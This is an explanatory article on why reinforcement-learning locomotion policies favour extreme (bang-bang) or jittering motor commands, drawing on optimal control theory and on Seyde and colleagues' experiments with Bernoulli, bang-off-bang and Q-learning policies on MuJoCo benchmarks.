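# Bang-bang and jittering actions in learned locomotion policies

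## Actuator commands, benchmark scores and two kinds of rough control

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more reward. Making a simulated body walk or run is one of the field's standard tests. On many of these tests, programs that can only switch each motor between full torque forward and full torque backward score about as well as programs that can also choose any torque in between. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) reported this for most of its eight simulated tasks, five of which involve walking or running. The programs that could choose any torque often ended up near the two extremes as well.

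Large commands are a problem for anyone who wants to run a learned policy on a real machine, where energy and maintenance cost money. People also complain about commands that change abruptly from one moment to the next, whatever their size. Large commands and fast-changing commands often occur together, and much of the literature uses one word for both, but theory and reward formulas treat them differently.

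### One control step

Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah* documents the control loop for HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional running body with a back leg and a front leg. Motors drive the thigh, shin and foot joints of each leg, six in all. At each control step, the policy, which is the neural network being trained, receives the state, seventeen numbers that describe the body's posture and velocities. It outputs an action, which sets the torque at each joint with a number between -1 and 1. These bounds represent the strongest permitted torque in either direction. The simulator holds the torques for five physics steps of 0.01 seconds each, then returns a new state and a reward. The reward is the forward speed over that interval minus a small penalty for large actions.

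One action every 0.05 seconds is a control frequency of 20 Hz. An episode lasts 1000 control steps, or 50 seconds of simulated time. The sum of its rewards is the return, which is the score listed in benchmark tables. Training usually maximises the discounted return instead, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. With the common choice γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight.

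The HalfCheetah state contains positions and velocities but not the previous action, and no reward term depends on how much the action changes between steps. Seyde and colleagues had to add the previous action to the state before they could penalize a policy for changing its commands.

How rapidly a command switches in physical time also depends on the control frequency. A command that flips at every step completes a full cycle in two steps, so it oscillates at 10 Hz on HalfCheetah, which runs at 20 Hz, and at 50 Hz on a task that runs at 100 Hz. Seyde and colleagues' tasks run at 40 to 100 Hz by default, and some physical robots run faster control loops.

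Not every action is a torque. *dm_control* (Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues, 2020) describes software that includes a position-controlled humanoid, whose actions set target positions that the actuators move the joints toward. An extreme action sets the target at the end of a joint's range, and the resulting torque depends on where the joint already is and how stiffly the actuator responds.

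### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from two collections of tasks that run on MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), a physics engine that computes how jointed bodies move and collide. According to Gymnasium's *MuJoCo* overview, DeepMind acquired it in October 2021 and released it as open source in 2022.

*DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) set out a family of tasks with a common format. Every action component lies between -1 and 1. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, and episodes last 1000 steps, so returns run from 0 to 1000 on every benchmark task and researchers can average them across tasks. The bodies range from a hopper with four actuators, through a cheetah and a walker with six each, to a humanoid with 21. The 2020 release added a quadruped with 12 and a dog with 38. It also gave a rule of thumb that a perfect 1000 is usually out of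 reach, but anything below 800 is certainly sub-optimal. *V-Simba* (2026), a paper on learning control from images, still calls the suite a standard benchmark.

Gymnasium is the maintained successor of OpenAI Gym, a software library released in 2016. Of its eleven MuJoCo tasks, the relevant ones here are HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. Their returns have no common maximum. A HalfCheetah return of 10,000 means an average forward speed of about 10 metres per second after the penalty for large actions, and a faster runner scores more, whereas the Control Suite's cheetah gets no extra reward for exceeding 10 metres per second. According to Gymnasium's documentation, training results on the current version 5 differ from those on version 4, although HalfCheetah is among the exceptions.

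The Control Suite's humanoid has 21 actuators, while Gymnasium's similarly named *Humanoid* has 17. Action components on Gymnasium's *Humanoid* also run only from -0.4 to 0.4, so its raw data contains no actions "near 1", even when the policy drives the motors as hard as it can.

Because learning algorithms find and exploit weaknesses in simulators, "DeepMind Control Suite" reports that every task was tested with a variety of algorithms and revised until the physics was stable and at least one algorithm solved the task as intended. These checks guard against a body that gains speed from numerical errors, but they do not test whether the commands used to solve the task would suit a motor.

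### The learning algorithms

Five algorithms recur in the evidence. All of them train a neural-network policy, but they differ mainly in where the signal for improvement comes from. Four improve the policy using a critic, a second network that estimates the future return of taking a given action in a given state. These four also learn from stored past experience, not only from what the current policy has just done.

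- PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) runs the current policy, makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and limits how far each update can move the policy.
- SAC (Soft Actor-Critic) moves the policy towards actions that its critics rate highly, with a bonus for keeping the choice of action random.
- MPO (Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation) samples a batch of candidate actions for each stored state, weights them by the critic's estimates, and fits the policy to the weighted batch.
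- TD3 (Twin Delayed DDPG) follows the slope of the critic, but trains two critics and takes the lower estimate, to counter over-optimism.
- D4PG (Distributed Distributional Deterministic Policy Gradients) also follows the slope of the critic, which in this case predicts a whole distribution of possible returns.

TD3 and D4PG are descendants of DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient), which *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015) introduced. A DDPG policy outputs a single action for each state. Training uses the critic to find the direction in which a small change to that action would raise the estimated return, then shifts the policy in that direction.

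PPO, SAC and MPO normally train Gaussian policies. For each action component, the network outputs a mean and a spread, and the action is a random draw from the corresponding normal distribution. Because a normal distribution has no bounds, the software either clips the draw to the permitted range or squashes it with a smooth function such as the hyperbolic tangent. The draws also add some variation from step to step, so two nearly identical states can produce visibly different commands even though the means hardly differ. TD3 and D4PG output a single action and add noise to it during training, also for exploration, but normally drop the noise during testing.

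### Large commands and fast-changing commands

An action component is saturated when it lies at or very near one of its bounds. Control is bang-bang when it uses only the two extreme values. Jitter is rapid change of any size from step to step. A single command can be saturated, but jitter requires a sequence of commands.

Four artificial traces of one joint, each 20 steps long, show how the terms differ. On HalfCheetah each would last one second. The table also gives the sum of the squared actions, which a typical control cost penalizes, and the sum of the squared differences between successive actions, which a typical action-change penalty uses. The last column gives how far an ideal joint without friction or gravity would travel from rest, scaled so that the shortest distance is 1.

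| Trace | Saturated | Bang-bang | Jittering | Squared actions | Squared changes | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant +1 | yes | yes, without a switch | no | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| +1 for ten steps, then -1 for ten | yes | yes | no | 20 | 4 | 100 |
| +1 and -1 in alternation | yes | yes | yes | 20 | 76 | 10 |
| +0.1 and -0.1 in alternation | no | no | yes | 0.2 | 0.76 | 1 |

The constant trace is bang-bang only in the trivial sense that it stays at one of the two permitted values. Most people would reserve the term for a signal that switches between them.

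The control cost is the same for the first three traces, so it does not distinguish a steady push from a command that reverses twenty times a second. It is very low for the small alternation. An action-change penalty does separate the steady push from the full alternation, but it is higher for one full switch (4) than for nineteen small reversals (0.76) because it squares the size of each change. A low penalty therefore does not prove that a signal is smooth. Frequency does not distinguish the two alternating traces, which both oscillate at the highest frequency the control loop can produce and differ only in amplitude.

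A histogram of actions has the opposite limitation. The single switch and the full alternation each contain ten commands at +1 and ten at -1, so their histograms are identical. Seyde and colleagues plotted histograms of the actions of trained policies, pooled over 1000 steps. These plots are good evidence of saturation, but they do not show the order of the commands.

The distances help to explain why a benchmark score may hide jitter. The full alternation uses as much squared torque as the constant push but moves the joint only one twentieth as far, because each backward command cancels the speed that the forward command has just produced. A body with mass averages its inputs over time, and Seyde and colleagues suggest that the robot's dynamics act as a low-pass filter, a system that lets slow changes through and damps fast ones. Adding a small alternation to a useful, slowly varying torque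 therefore hardly changes the body's motion or a reward that measures forward speed. The ideal joint leaves out the response of a gearbox or flexible link, and it leaves out contact with the ground, where a badly timed push can matter much more.

Real policies are also more complicated than any of the four traces. A humanoid has many joints, and the command to one may stay at its bound while the command to another jitters around zero.

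### Reports before the systematic study

Practitioners had noticed rough control before anyone studied it in its own right. The 2015 paper that introduced DDPG already added a small action penalty to the reward in every MuJoCo task, and in its locomotion tasks it also penalised hard impacts so that the bodies would move smoothly and not hop. Seyde and colleagues say the field knew colloquially of the preference for extreme actions, and the earlier observers they cite include two groups that made quite different kinds of observation.

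Novati and Koumoutsakos (2018), in *Remember and Forget for Experience Replay*, used the OpenAI Gym versions of the MuJoCo tasks. They wrote that DDPG often finds only bang-bang schemes unless its policy is constrained, and they suspected that the critic was the cause. For states stored earlier in training, they compared the action distribution at that time with the current one, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. With their noise setting, the largest possible value was 850 for Humanoid and 300 for Walker2d, which would require every action component to have moved from one bound to the other. The averages were around 100 and 50, well below the maximum but large enough to show that the command for a given state had changed a lot during training. This is indirect evidence of large actions, and little evidence about jitter, because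 it does not show how the command changed from step to step within an episode. They also noted that their own, more cautious training method was slower than the ordinary one to find bang-bang policies on Swimmer and HumanoidStandup, which suggests that extreme actions earned more reward on those two tasks.

The other report concerns a robot hand rather than a walking robot. In *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019) used D4PG to train policies for a tendon-driven hand with touch sensors. They write in the introduction that agents trained only to maximise reward often settle on fast, high-impact "bang-bang control", which may be optimal for return but can damage the robot or whatever it touches. They present this as motivation for their method and do not measure it there. They use the term to mean something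 closer to violent motion than to a particular pattern of commands.

Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, came closest to the locomotion problem, with experiments on a simulated humanoid and a simulated four-legged robot. They too thought that such solutions may well maximise reward, but that on a physical system they would waste energy, cause wear and excite unintended vibrations. However, they used "bang-bang" for signals with both high amplitude and high frequency. Of the four traces, only the full alternation fits that description. The small alternation has too little amplitude, and the single switch has too low a frequency, although a control theorist would call the single switch a textbook case of bang-bang control.

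## What optimal control theory predicts about extreme actions

In the 1950s, control theorists studied how to bring a machine to rest as quickly as possible when its motors had limited strength. Many assumed that the motors should always run at full power in one direction or the other. Bellman, Glicksberg and Gross (1956), in *On the "bang-bang" control problem*, proved this for linear systems that settle back to rest when left alone, and credited Bushaw, LaSalle and Rose with proofs of various cases. LaSalle extended the theory to linear systems whose coefficients change over time. Seyde and colleagues cite his 1959 and 1960 papers for the optimality of bang-bang control in minimum-time problems.

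These results concern ideal control of a system with known equations of motion and involve no learning. They can therefore help show whether extreme actions are optimal for the stated objective, regardless of the algorithm used to optimize it.

### The best action at each instant

Seyde and colleagues consider a system in continuous time with a single action a:

s′ = f(s) + g(s)a, with −1 ≤ a ≤ 1

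Here s is the state and s′ is its rate of change. The function f gives the motion with no command, and g gives how strongly and in which direction the action pushes each component of the state. The key assumption is that the action enters linearly, so doubling it doubles the push. Joint torques enter the equations of motion of a jointed body this way, and so does the target position of a simple position-controlled joint, as long as the resulting torque stays within the torque limit.

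The objective is to maximise the integral of r(s) − c(a) over time, where r is a reward for the state s and c is a penalty for the action a.

An action a changes the state and therefore all later rewards, so it should not be chosen to maximise the immediate reward alone. The theory accounts for later rewards with the costate p, a list of numbers with one entry per state component. Each entry is the increase in the best attainable future reward per unit of a small increase in that component. If the task is to stop at a mark, for example, extra speed towards the mark raises future reward at the start and lowers it near the end, so the costate entry for speed goes from positive to negative.

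The Hamiltonian combines the present reward with the value of the direction in which the state is moving:

H = r(s) − c(a) + p·(f(s) + g(s)a)

Pontryagin's maximum principle states that, at every instant on an optimal trajectory, the action maximises the Hamiltonian H for the current state s and costate p. The costate evolves according to p′ = −∂H/∂s. Every optimal trajectory satisfies the principle, but some trajectories that are not optimal may also satisfy it.

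Only two terms of H contain the action, and together they equal σa − c(a), where σ = p·g(s). Control theorists call σ the switching function. If actions are free, c(a) is zero and only σa remains. This is a straight line in a, so its maximum over the interval from −1 to 1 lies at an end:

- a = +1 when σ is positive,
- a = −1 when σ is negative,
- a is undetermined when σ is zero.

The size of σ determines how much worse a wrong action is, but not which action is best, so half torque is worse than full torque even when σ is tiny.

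With several motors, each has its own switching function. If the action penalty is zero or a sum of separate terms for each motor, the maximisation splits into one problem per motor. HalfCheetah has six motors, so with no action penalty, the optimal action would be one of 2⁶ = 64 combinations of extremes whenever no switching function is zero.

### What an action cost changes

Seyde and colleagues also consider a cost equal to the absolute value |a|, as when fuel use is proportional to thrust. For a positive action, σa − |a| equals (σ − 1)a, which increases with a only if σ exceeds 1. By the same argument, a negative action is worthwhile only if σ is below −1. Between these thresholds the best action is zero, so the result is bang-off-bang control.

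With a squared cost, σa − a² is a parabola that peaks at a = σ/2. The best action is therefore σ/2 if that lies within the bounds, and the nearer bound otherwise.

| Switching function σ | No action cost | Cost \|a\| | Cost a² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row matters for benchmarks. A squared cost makes graded actions possible but does not rule out saturation. If the cost is wa², the best action is σ/(2w), which reaches the bound once |σ| reaches 2w. With w = 0.1, a switching function of only 0.2 is enough to saturate the action. Whether an optimal policy saturates therefore depends on how large the cost is relative to the reward at stake.

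None of the three solutions contains the previous action. A squared cost still reduces abrupt changes indirectly, because σ/2 varies continuously whenever σ does. A cost on |a| leaves the jumps in place and adds a third action level.

### Moving a mass by one metre

One example is a 1 kg mass on a frictionless track that has to move 1 m, starting and ending at rest, with a force of at most 1 N in either direction. This system is called the double integrator because integrating the force once gives the velocity and integrating again gives the position. Liberzon's textbook *Calculus of Variations and Optimal Control* uses it as the first example of a time-optimal problem.

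The force acts directly on the velocity, so σ is the costate entry for velocity. Under the costate equation, the position entry is constant and the velocity entry is a straight line in time. A straight line that is not identically zero crosses zero at most once, so the force switches at most once. In this example the force is +1 for one second and then −1 for one second. At the switch, the mass has covered half a metre and reached 1 m/s. The move takes 2 s, and the effort (the integral of the squared force) is 2.

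Minimizing effort gives a different motion. *Best Approximation Optimal Control for Infeasible Double Integrator and Douglas–Rachford Algorithm* (2026) notes that the minimum-energy force without a bound is affine in time, meaning that its graph is a straight line. For this move, it falls from 6/T² to −6/T², where T is the duration. The starting force fits within the bound only if T is at least √6, or about 2.45 s. At that duration the effort is about 0.82, so 22% more time reduces the effort by 59%. Longer moves take even less effort, since the effort is 12/T³. For durations between 2 and 2.45 s, the least-effort force stays at +1 at first, then ramps down and finishes at −1.

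The next table compares four motions. Fuel is the integral of the absolute force, and total change is the sum of the sizes of every rise and fall in the force between the start and the end of the motion.

| Motion | Duration (s) | Largest force | Fuel | Effort | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bang-bang | 2.00 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Bang-off-bang | 2.45 | 1 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 2.00 |
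| Steadily falling force | 2.45 | 1 | 1.22 | 0.82 | 2.00 |
| Constant push, then equal braking | 2.45 | 0.67 | 1.63 | 1.09 | 1.33 |

The last row comes from a separate optimisation problem, which minimises the control's total change. *Optimal control of the double integrator with minimum total variation* (2019) proves that the solution is piecewise constant, with one switch halfway through. Its total change is exactly two thirds that of the minimum-energy control. The control that changes least overall can therefore include an abrupt switch. An action-change penalty that squares each difference would instead favour the minimum-energy control.

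The time-optimal solution can also be written as a policy that chooses the force from the current state, without a timetable. Let x be the position relative to the target and v the velocity. The policy applies +1 on one side of the curve x = −½|v|v and −1 on the other, and the mass then follows the curve to the target. Two very close states on opposite sides of the curve receive opposite commands, although the mass crosses the curve only once.

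### Extreme actions with few switches

The single switch is an instance of a more general theorem. For a linear system with n state variables and real, distinct, negative eigenvalues, Bellman and colleagues proved that some time-optimal control uses only extreme values and switches each action component at most n − 1 times. Real negative eigenvalues mean that the undisturbed system decays without oscillating. In their proof, each action component has the same sign as a sum of n exponential functions of time, which can cross zero at most n − 1 times unless it is zero everywhere. Liberzon gives a later version that requires only real eigenvalues, so it covers the double integrator, where n = 2.

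A linear system with seventeen state variables, the same number as HalfCheetah, would need at most 16 switches per motor to complete a time-optimal manoeuvre, however long it took. A policy that reversed a motor at every step of a 1000-step episode would switch it 999 times. HalfCheetah is not linear, and running is not a single manoeuvre with a fixed end, so the limit of 16 does not apply to it. But the comparison shows that a controller can use extreme actions and still switch rarely.

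Oscillating systems may need more switches. For a unit mass on a spring of unit stiffness, the switching function is a sine wave, so the time-optimal force reverses every π seconds, or half the natural period. A longer manoeuvre needs more reversals, but their spacing depends on the natural period, not on the control step.

According to Liberzon, extreme actions are sufficient for a linear system to reach any state that it can reach in the same time with graded actions within these bounds. He needs a stronger condition, normality, to show that every time-optimal control must be bang-bang. Under normality, each motor alone can steer the entire system.

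Two separate masses illustrate the difference. One has to move 1 m and the other 0.5 m, and the task ends when both are at rest at their targets. The first mass needs the full 2 s, and only one sequence of forces can move it in that time. The second mass has time to spare, so it can use a smoothly falling force that never exceeds 0.75, or it can push at full force forwards for 0.75 s, backwards for 1 s and forwards again for 0.25 s. The task takes 2 s either way. A walking body has many joints, and some of them may have similar spare time at any moment. If so, a policy limited to extreme actions could match the best return, but this would not show that extreme actions were necessary.

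The switch count also assumes that only the actions are bounded. Joint and speed limits restrict the state as well, which can change the switching pattern. *Chattering Phenomena in Time-Optimal Control for High-Order Chain-of-Integrator Systems* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) develops a theory of chattering for systems of this kind, in which each state variable is the rate of change of the next.

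### Singular arcs

The sign rule does not determine the action when σ is zero. This does not affect the trajectory if σ is zero only at isolated instants. But if σ stays at zero for a stretch of time, that part of the trajectory is a singular arc, and the best action there may be an intermediate one.

Liberzon gives an example with two state variables, where x₁′ = x₂² − 1 and x₂′ = a. The task is to bring x₁ from 1 to 0 as fast as possible, with x₂ equal to zero at the start and the end. While x₂ is zero, x₁ falls at its maximum rate of 1. Any nonzero action moves x₂ away from zero and slows the fall of x₁. The only optimal action is therefore zero throughout, even though the objective does not penalize actions.

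A linear, controllable system with constant coefficients has no singular arcs in minimum-time problems with one action, but it can have them with some rewards on the state. Seyde and colleagues state the result without this restriction. One counterexample is a point whose velocity equals the action and whose reward is −x². This system is linear and controllable, but the best policy moves to x = 0 at full speed and then stays there with a = 0, which is a singular arc. Tasks that reward holding a posture or a target speed have a similar structure. The Control Suite's cheetah earns nothing extra above 10 metres per second, so it could also reach states in which a small nudge in any direction has no value. In those states, the maximum principle would not rank any action above another.

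A policy that can choose only −1 or 1 cannot output the zero that such an arc requires, and can only approximate it by alternating between the two. At 20 Hz, a unit mass that receives +1 and −1 in turn oscillates over a range of about 0.6 mm, too little to have much effect on a reward that depends on position. The jitter in this case comes from the restriction to two actions, since the true optimum is smooth.

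### Fuller's problem

Chattering can also be the true optimum. Fuller's problem has the same unit mass and force bound, and the mass must still come to rest at the target. But the objective is to minimise the integral of x², the squared distance from the target, instead of the time taken, with no penalty on the force.

Liberzon rules out singular arcs before the mass reaches the target, so the optimal force is bang-bang. The time-optimal policy starts to brake when the remaining distance is 0.5v², whereas Fuller's solution starts at about 0.445v². The mass therefore gets close to the target sooner but overshoots it by about 0.055v², then returns and repeats the manoeuvre on a smaller scale. The force switches infinitely often in a finite time, because each interval between switches lasts about 24% as long as the one before. If one interval lasted 1 s, the third after it would last 0.014 s,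 less than one control step at 20 Hz.

Small differences in the objective determine whether the optimal control chatters. Liberzon reports that for a cost of |x| raised to the power ν, the optimal control needs only one switch when ν is below about 0.35 and switches infinitely often above that value. In *Regularization of chattering phenomena via bounded variation controls*, Caponigro, Ghezzi and colleagues cite a proof that chattering survives small changes to the problem for a broad class of systems with one action. With two action components, the optimal trajectories can be chaotic, as Hildebrand, Lokutsievskiy and Zelikin showed for a problem with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost in *Generic fractal structure of the optimal synthesis*.

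The benefit of all this switching is very small, however, and it is hard to distinguish from control that switches less by score alone. For a mass that starts at the target with a speed of 1 m/s, the minimum integral of x² is about 0.268. The time-optimal control switches only once, and its integral is only about 0.2% higher. Caponigro and colleagues solved the same problem with an added penalty on the total change of the force. With a penalty weight of 0.001, the total change fell from infinity to about 3, where a single full reversal counts as 2. The integral of x² rose by 0.00029, or about 0.1%.

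Caponigro and colleagues also remark that penalizing the squared action does not prevent chattering. This is true of a policy restricted to the two extremes, because its squared action is always 1. When actions in Fuller's problem can also take intermediate values, the penalty gives the continuous solution σ/(2w) within the bounds, so the infinite switching disappears.

### From ideal control to a trained policy

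Reinforcement learning departs from these assumptions in several ways, and some of them matter much more than others.

Discounting affects this prediction the least. It multiplies rewards and action penalties at a given moment by the same factor, so the best action is still an extreme when actions aren't penalized. It can change when the policy switches between extremes, because heavier discounting gives less weight to the consequences of braking late.

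Random disturbances also do little to change the prediction of extreme actions if their size does not depend on the action. They add a term to the equation for the value of a state, but the action does not appear in that term, so the comparison between actions remains linear. Seyde and colleagues state that similar derivations are possible with this kind of noise but do not carry them out. If larger actions produced larger disturbances, as they might in a real motor, the argument would fail, and moderate actions could become optimal even without an explicit cost.

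In discrete time, with a short control step of length h, the value of an action is roughly h(σa − c(a)) plus a remainder of order h². When actions carry no penalty (c = 0), the first term favours an extreme. The remainder can favour an intermediate action, but it matters only where σ is close to zero, near a switch or on a singular arc. For example, suppose the unit mass has to travel 1.1 m under 20 Hz control. The ideal switch comes at 1.049 s, between two control steps. A policy with only two actions that switches at 1.05 s stops 2.5 mm too far, while a policy with graded actions can correct for the timing with an intermediate command.

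Seyde and colleagues acknowledge that the maximum principle does not carry over directly to discrete time. The discrete-time version they cite requires a convex set of actions, meaning one that contains every value between any two of its members. A set containing only −1 and 1 is not convex, unlike the full interval between them. They argue that their control steps are short enough to approximate continuous time, but this is a judgement from experience, with no bound on the error. They also argue that chattering cannot occur in their setting because an episode has finitely many steps. They are right by the strict definition, but a policy can still reverse its command at every step, which is the behavior an engineer would notice.

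Ground contact is a larger gap. The costate equation requires derivatives of the dynamics along the trajectory, but the body's velocities change almost instantly when a foot lands. Between impacts, the torques may still act linearly, so a preference for extreme actions is plausible there. But a small change in torque may determine whether the foot lands at all or slips, and a function linear in a cannot describe that effect. The derivation by Seyde and colleagues does not treat contact separately, although most of their tasks involve walking or running.

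The most serious difference is that training finds only an approximate optimum. The maximum principle describes an exact solution, while a learning algorithm relies on a critic or sampled returns that contain errors, and stops at whatever policy it has reached. Seyde and colleagues present the theory as an intuition for what their policies do. They do not solve for the optimal controls of their walking bodies, which would be very hard.

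The closest thing to a direct check is an experiment with a pendulum that has to swing upright. This task is simple enough for value iteration, which computes the best action for each state numerically. The experiment compared these solutions with policies trained by reinforcement learning, using no action cost, an absolute cost and a squared cost. With the absolute cost, bang-off-bang control is optimal. Even so, the Gaussian policy learned much faster than a policy restricted to −1, 0 and 1, which often picked zero and so explored slowly.

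## Experiments that allow only extreme actions

Seyde and colleagues did not know the optimal controls for their walking bodies, so they had to test the preference for extreme actions indirectly. They removed all the intermediate actions and measured how much return the policies lost.

### A coin flip for each motor

Seyde and colleagues replaced the Gaussian policy's mean and spread for each action component with a single number, the probability p of choosing +1, and left the rest of each algorithm largely unchanged. At every control step, the resulting Bernoulli policy sends each actuator either +1, with that actuator's probability p, or -1. Given the state, it samples these values independently, so the network for a dog with 38 actuators needs to output only 38 probabilities, even though there are 2³⁸ (about 275 billion) possible actions.

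A Bernoulli policy, which samples each action as either +1 or −1, can imitate a moderate torque. If it picks +1 with probability 0.75, the average action is 0.5, and a heavy body responds mostly to the average. But two successive samples differ 37.5% of the time, which at 40 Hz means 15 reversals a second on average. A policy that always took the more likely action would send a steady +1 in the same state. A Bernoulli policy with a good return may therefore jitter heavily or hardly at all.

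The experiment covered PPO, SAC, MPO and DreamerV2, an algorithm that learns a model of the task from camera images and trains its policy on the model's predictions. The coin flip works easily in PPO, which needs only the probability of the action taken, and in MPO, which fits the policy to a weighted batch of samples. SAC must calculate how the critic's estimate changes with the network's outputs. This is possible for a Gaussian draw, which equals the mean plus the spread times a random number, but a coin flip jumps between two values and has no useful slope. Seyde and colleagues used a standard approximation, the straight-through estimator, which replaces the slope of the flip with the slope of the probability. This estimator is biased, so a poor SAC result could come from it rather than from the restriction to two actions. They chose MPO for the follow-up experiments because it avoids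 this problem.

The experiments used eight Control Suite tasks for training, with four random seeds each. Five were locomotion tasks: Cheetah Run, Walker Walk, Quadruped Run, Humanoid Walk and Dog Walk. In two others, a cart swings up a pole, and in the last, a finger spins a hinged object.

### Where two actions are enough

On most tasks the Bernoulli and Gaussian policies had similar learning curves, and the Bernoulli policy sometimes did better. The four algorithms learn in different ways, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of one algorithm. But four seeds are too few to detect small differences.

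None of the exceptions that Seyde and colleagues discuss for these runs is a locomotion task. On Cartpole Swingup, where the reward includes an action penalty, the Bernoulli policy swung the pole up and balanced it, but its action set lacked the small commands that balancing needs, so it kept incurring the full penalty. A bang-off-bang version of MPO, which could also choose zero, avoided this loss of reward, although it learned more slowly on Walker Walk and on the sparse-reward cartpole task.

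The other two exceptions look more like training problems. SAC with a Bernoulli policy did worse on the cartpole tasks. SAC adjusts its bonus for randomness to bring the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, to a target. The entropy of a coin flip lies between 0 and 0.69, but the entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative, so the same target means different things for the two policies. Seyde and colleagues found that the Bernoulli policy could settle too early when there were few action components. DreamerV2 with a Bernoulli policy did poorly on Finger Spin, but its Gaussian version also had some difficulty there. Seyde and colleagues suggest that a good model of this task may be hard to learn from images, and harder still when the training data contain only extreme commands.

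### What Gaussian policies choose

Even if the two extreme actions are enough, a policy that is free to choose might prefer intermediate ones. Seyde and colleagues checked this by recording the actions of trained MPO policies over a 1000-step episode and sorting each action component into eleven bins. With bins of equal width, the outermost ones start at about ±0.82, so "extreme" here includes commands somewhat short of full torque.

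The Gaussian policies chose mostly extreme actions on the Finger, Walker and Quadruped tasks. On Cartpole Swingup, they used extreme actions to swing the pole up and actions near zero to hold it there, roughly as optimal control theory predicts when the squared size of an action is penalized.

Results were less uniform in Humanoid Walk, where some joints received mostly extreme commands, others did not, and the pattern varied with the random seed. Training reached different solutions under the same reward, so at least part of the pattern seems to come from the course of training rather than from a single best way to walk. Seyde and colleagues suggest that some policies end up in local optima, which solve the task well enough with large switches even though the reward penalizes large actions.

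### Extreme actions also explore more

The returns might also match because a Bernoulli policy finds good gaits more easily, and this makes up for it being worse at carrying out the best one. A policy has to discover a good gait before it can repeat it, and extreme actions are good for discovery.

A random walk shows the size of the effect. Suppose a policy pushes a 1 kg mass with independent random forces, 20 times a second. After n pushes, the spread of the mass's velocity is 0.05 × √n × s, where s is the standard deviation of the force. The next table gives the spread after 100 pushes, or five seconds.

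| Random force | Standard deviation s | Spread of velocity (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| +1 or -1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| -1, 0 or +1, equally likely | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Any value from -1 to 1, equally likely | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Gaussian with mean 0 and spread 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The coin flip has the largest standard deviation of any zero-mean force within the bounds. Seyde and colleagues saw the same ordering when they trained policies to move a point mass in a plane. In one task the mass started every episode at the centre and never received a reward, and the bang-bang policy covered the largest area. Its lead grew when they added a penalty on the squared action. The Gaussian and bang-off-bang policies could reduce this penalty by choosing smaller actions, but it was the same for every action available to the bang-bang policy.

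In the other task the mass was never reset, and circles in the plane gave rewards of different sizes. The bang-bang policy again covered the most ground, which helped it leave a circle with a small reward and find a better one. Its large commands could then make it harder to stay in the best circle.

They then tested exploration on Cartpole Swingup, Walker Walk and Quadruped Run, each with the usual dense reward, a sparse reward, and a sparse reward with an action penalty. To make the reward sparse for Walker and Quadruped, they set step rewards below 0.5 to zero and rescaled the rest to run from 0 to 1, so a step reward of 0.75 became 0.5. The action penalty was half the mean squared action, so a policy that used only extreme actions lost 0.5 at every step, or 500 per episode.

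With dense rewards, all three kinds of policy did about equally well. With sparse rewards and no action penalty, they reached similar final returns on the cartpole and Walker tasks, but the bang-bang policy got there sooner. When the penalty was added, the Gaussian and bang-off-bang policies learned to keep still, which avoided the penalty but earned no reward, while the bang-bang policy solved the tasks and incurred the penalty of 500. Before a policy has found any reward, every reduction in its actions immediately improves its return.

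Extreme actions can thus perform better solely because they improve exploration, at least when rewards are rare. The advantage was small with dense rewards, which most of the eight benchmark tasks have.

### Copying a finished policy

To examine the final solution separately, Seyde and colleagues used behavioural cloning, in which a student policy learns to imitate a trained teacher, in this case a Gaussian policy. The student controlled the body, and in every state it reached, training raised the probability of the action that the teacher would have taken. One student was Gaussian and copied these actions directly. The other was a Bernoulli policy, so Seyde and colleagues converted each of the teacher's actions to one of the two extremes for it to copy.

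The Bernoulli student did about as well as the Gaussian student on every task tested except Humanoid. Neither student had to discover a gait, because the teacher supplied an action in every state. Two action values must therefore be enough to carry out the teacher's gait, or something close to it, and better exploration cannot be the only reason Bernoulli policies score highly.

The teacher, however, had gone through ordinary training, with exploration and an imperfect critic. If that training had pushed its actions to the bounds for reasons unrelated to return, the student would have scored just as well. Cloning removes exploration from the student's learning but cannot explain why the teacher came to use extreme actions.

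The Bernoulli student rounds the teacher's commands to the extremes, so 0.3 becomes +1. Seyde and colleagues take the similar learning curves as evidence that the teacher was itself close to bang-bang, and their histograms support this for Finger, Walker and Quadruped. But the curves would also be similar if the teacher used moderate torques and the body moved about as well with them rounded. The reverse experiment, limiting a policy to half torque and measuring how much return it loses, would better show whether extremes are necessary.

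The Humanoid result is interesting because Humanoid Walk is not among the tasks on which Bernoulli policies reportedly fall short when trained from scratch. A plausible explanation is that the Gaussian teacher found a gait that depends on intermediate torques, while the Bernoulli policy trained from scratch found one that does not. The two policies would then achieve similar returns through quite different control.

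### Q-learning with three actions per motor

All the policies so far came from networks trained to output an action distribution. *Solving Continuous Control via Q-Learning* (Seyde, Werner and colleagues, 2022) introduces Decoupled Q-Networks (DecQN), a method that trains a critic but no policy network. It picks the action with the highest estimated value, except that with probability 0.1 it explores by choosing at random.

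This approach, called Q-learning, normally needs a separate estimate for every combination of actions. With three choices for each of the dog's 38 actuators, there are 3³⁸, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁸, combinations. DecQN instead gives each actuator its own value function and averages them:

Q(s, a) = (Q₁(s, a₁) + Q₂(s, a₂) + … + Q₃₈(s, a₃₈)) / 38

The network now needs 3 × 38 = 114 outputs. The average is highest when every term is at its highest, so the method can choose the best command for each actuator separately, although every term still depends on the state of the whole body.

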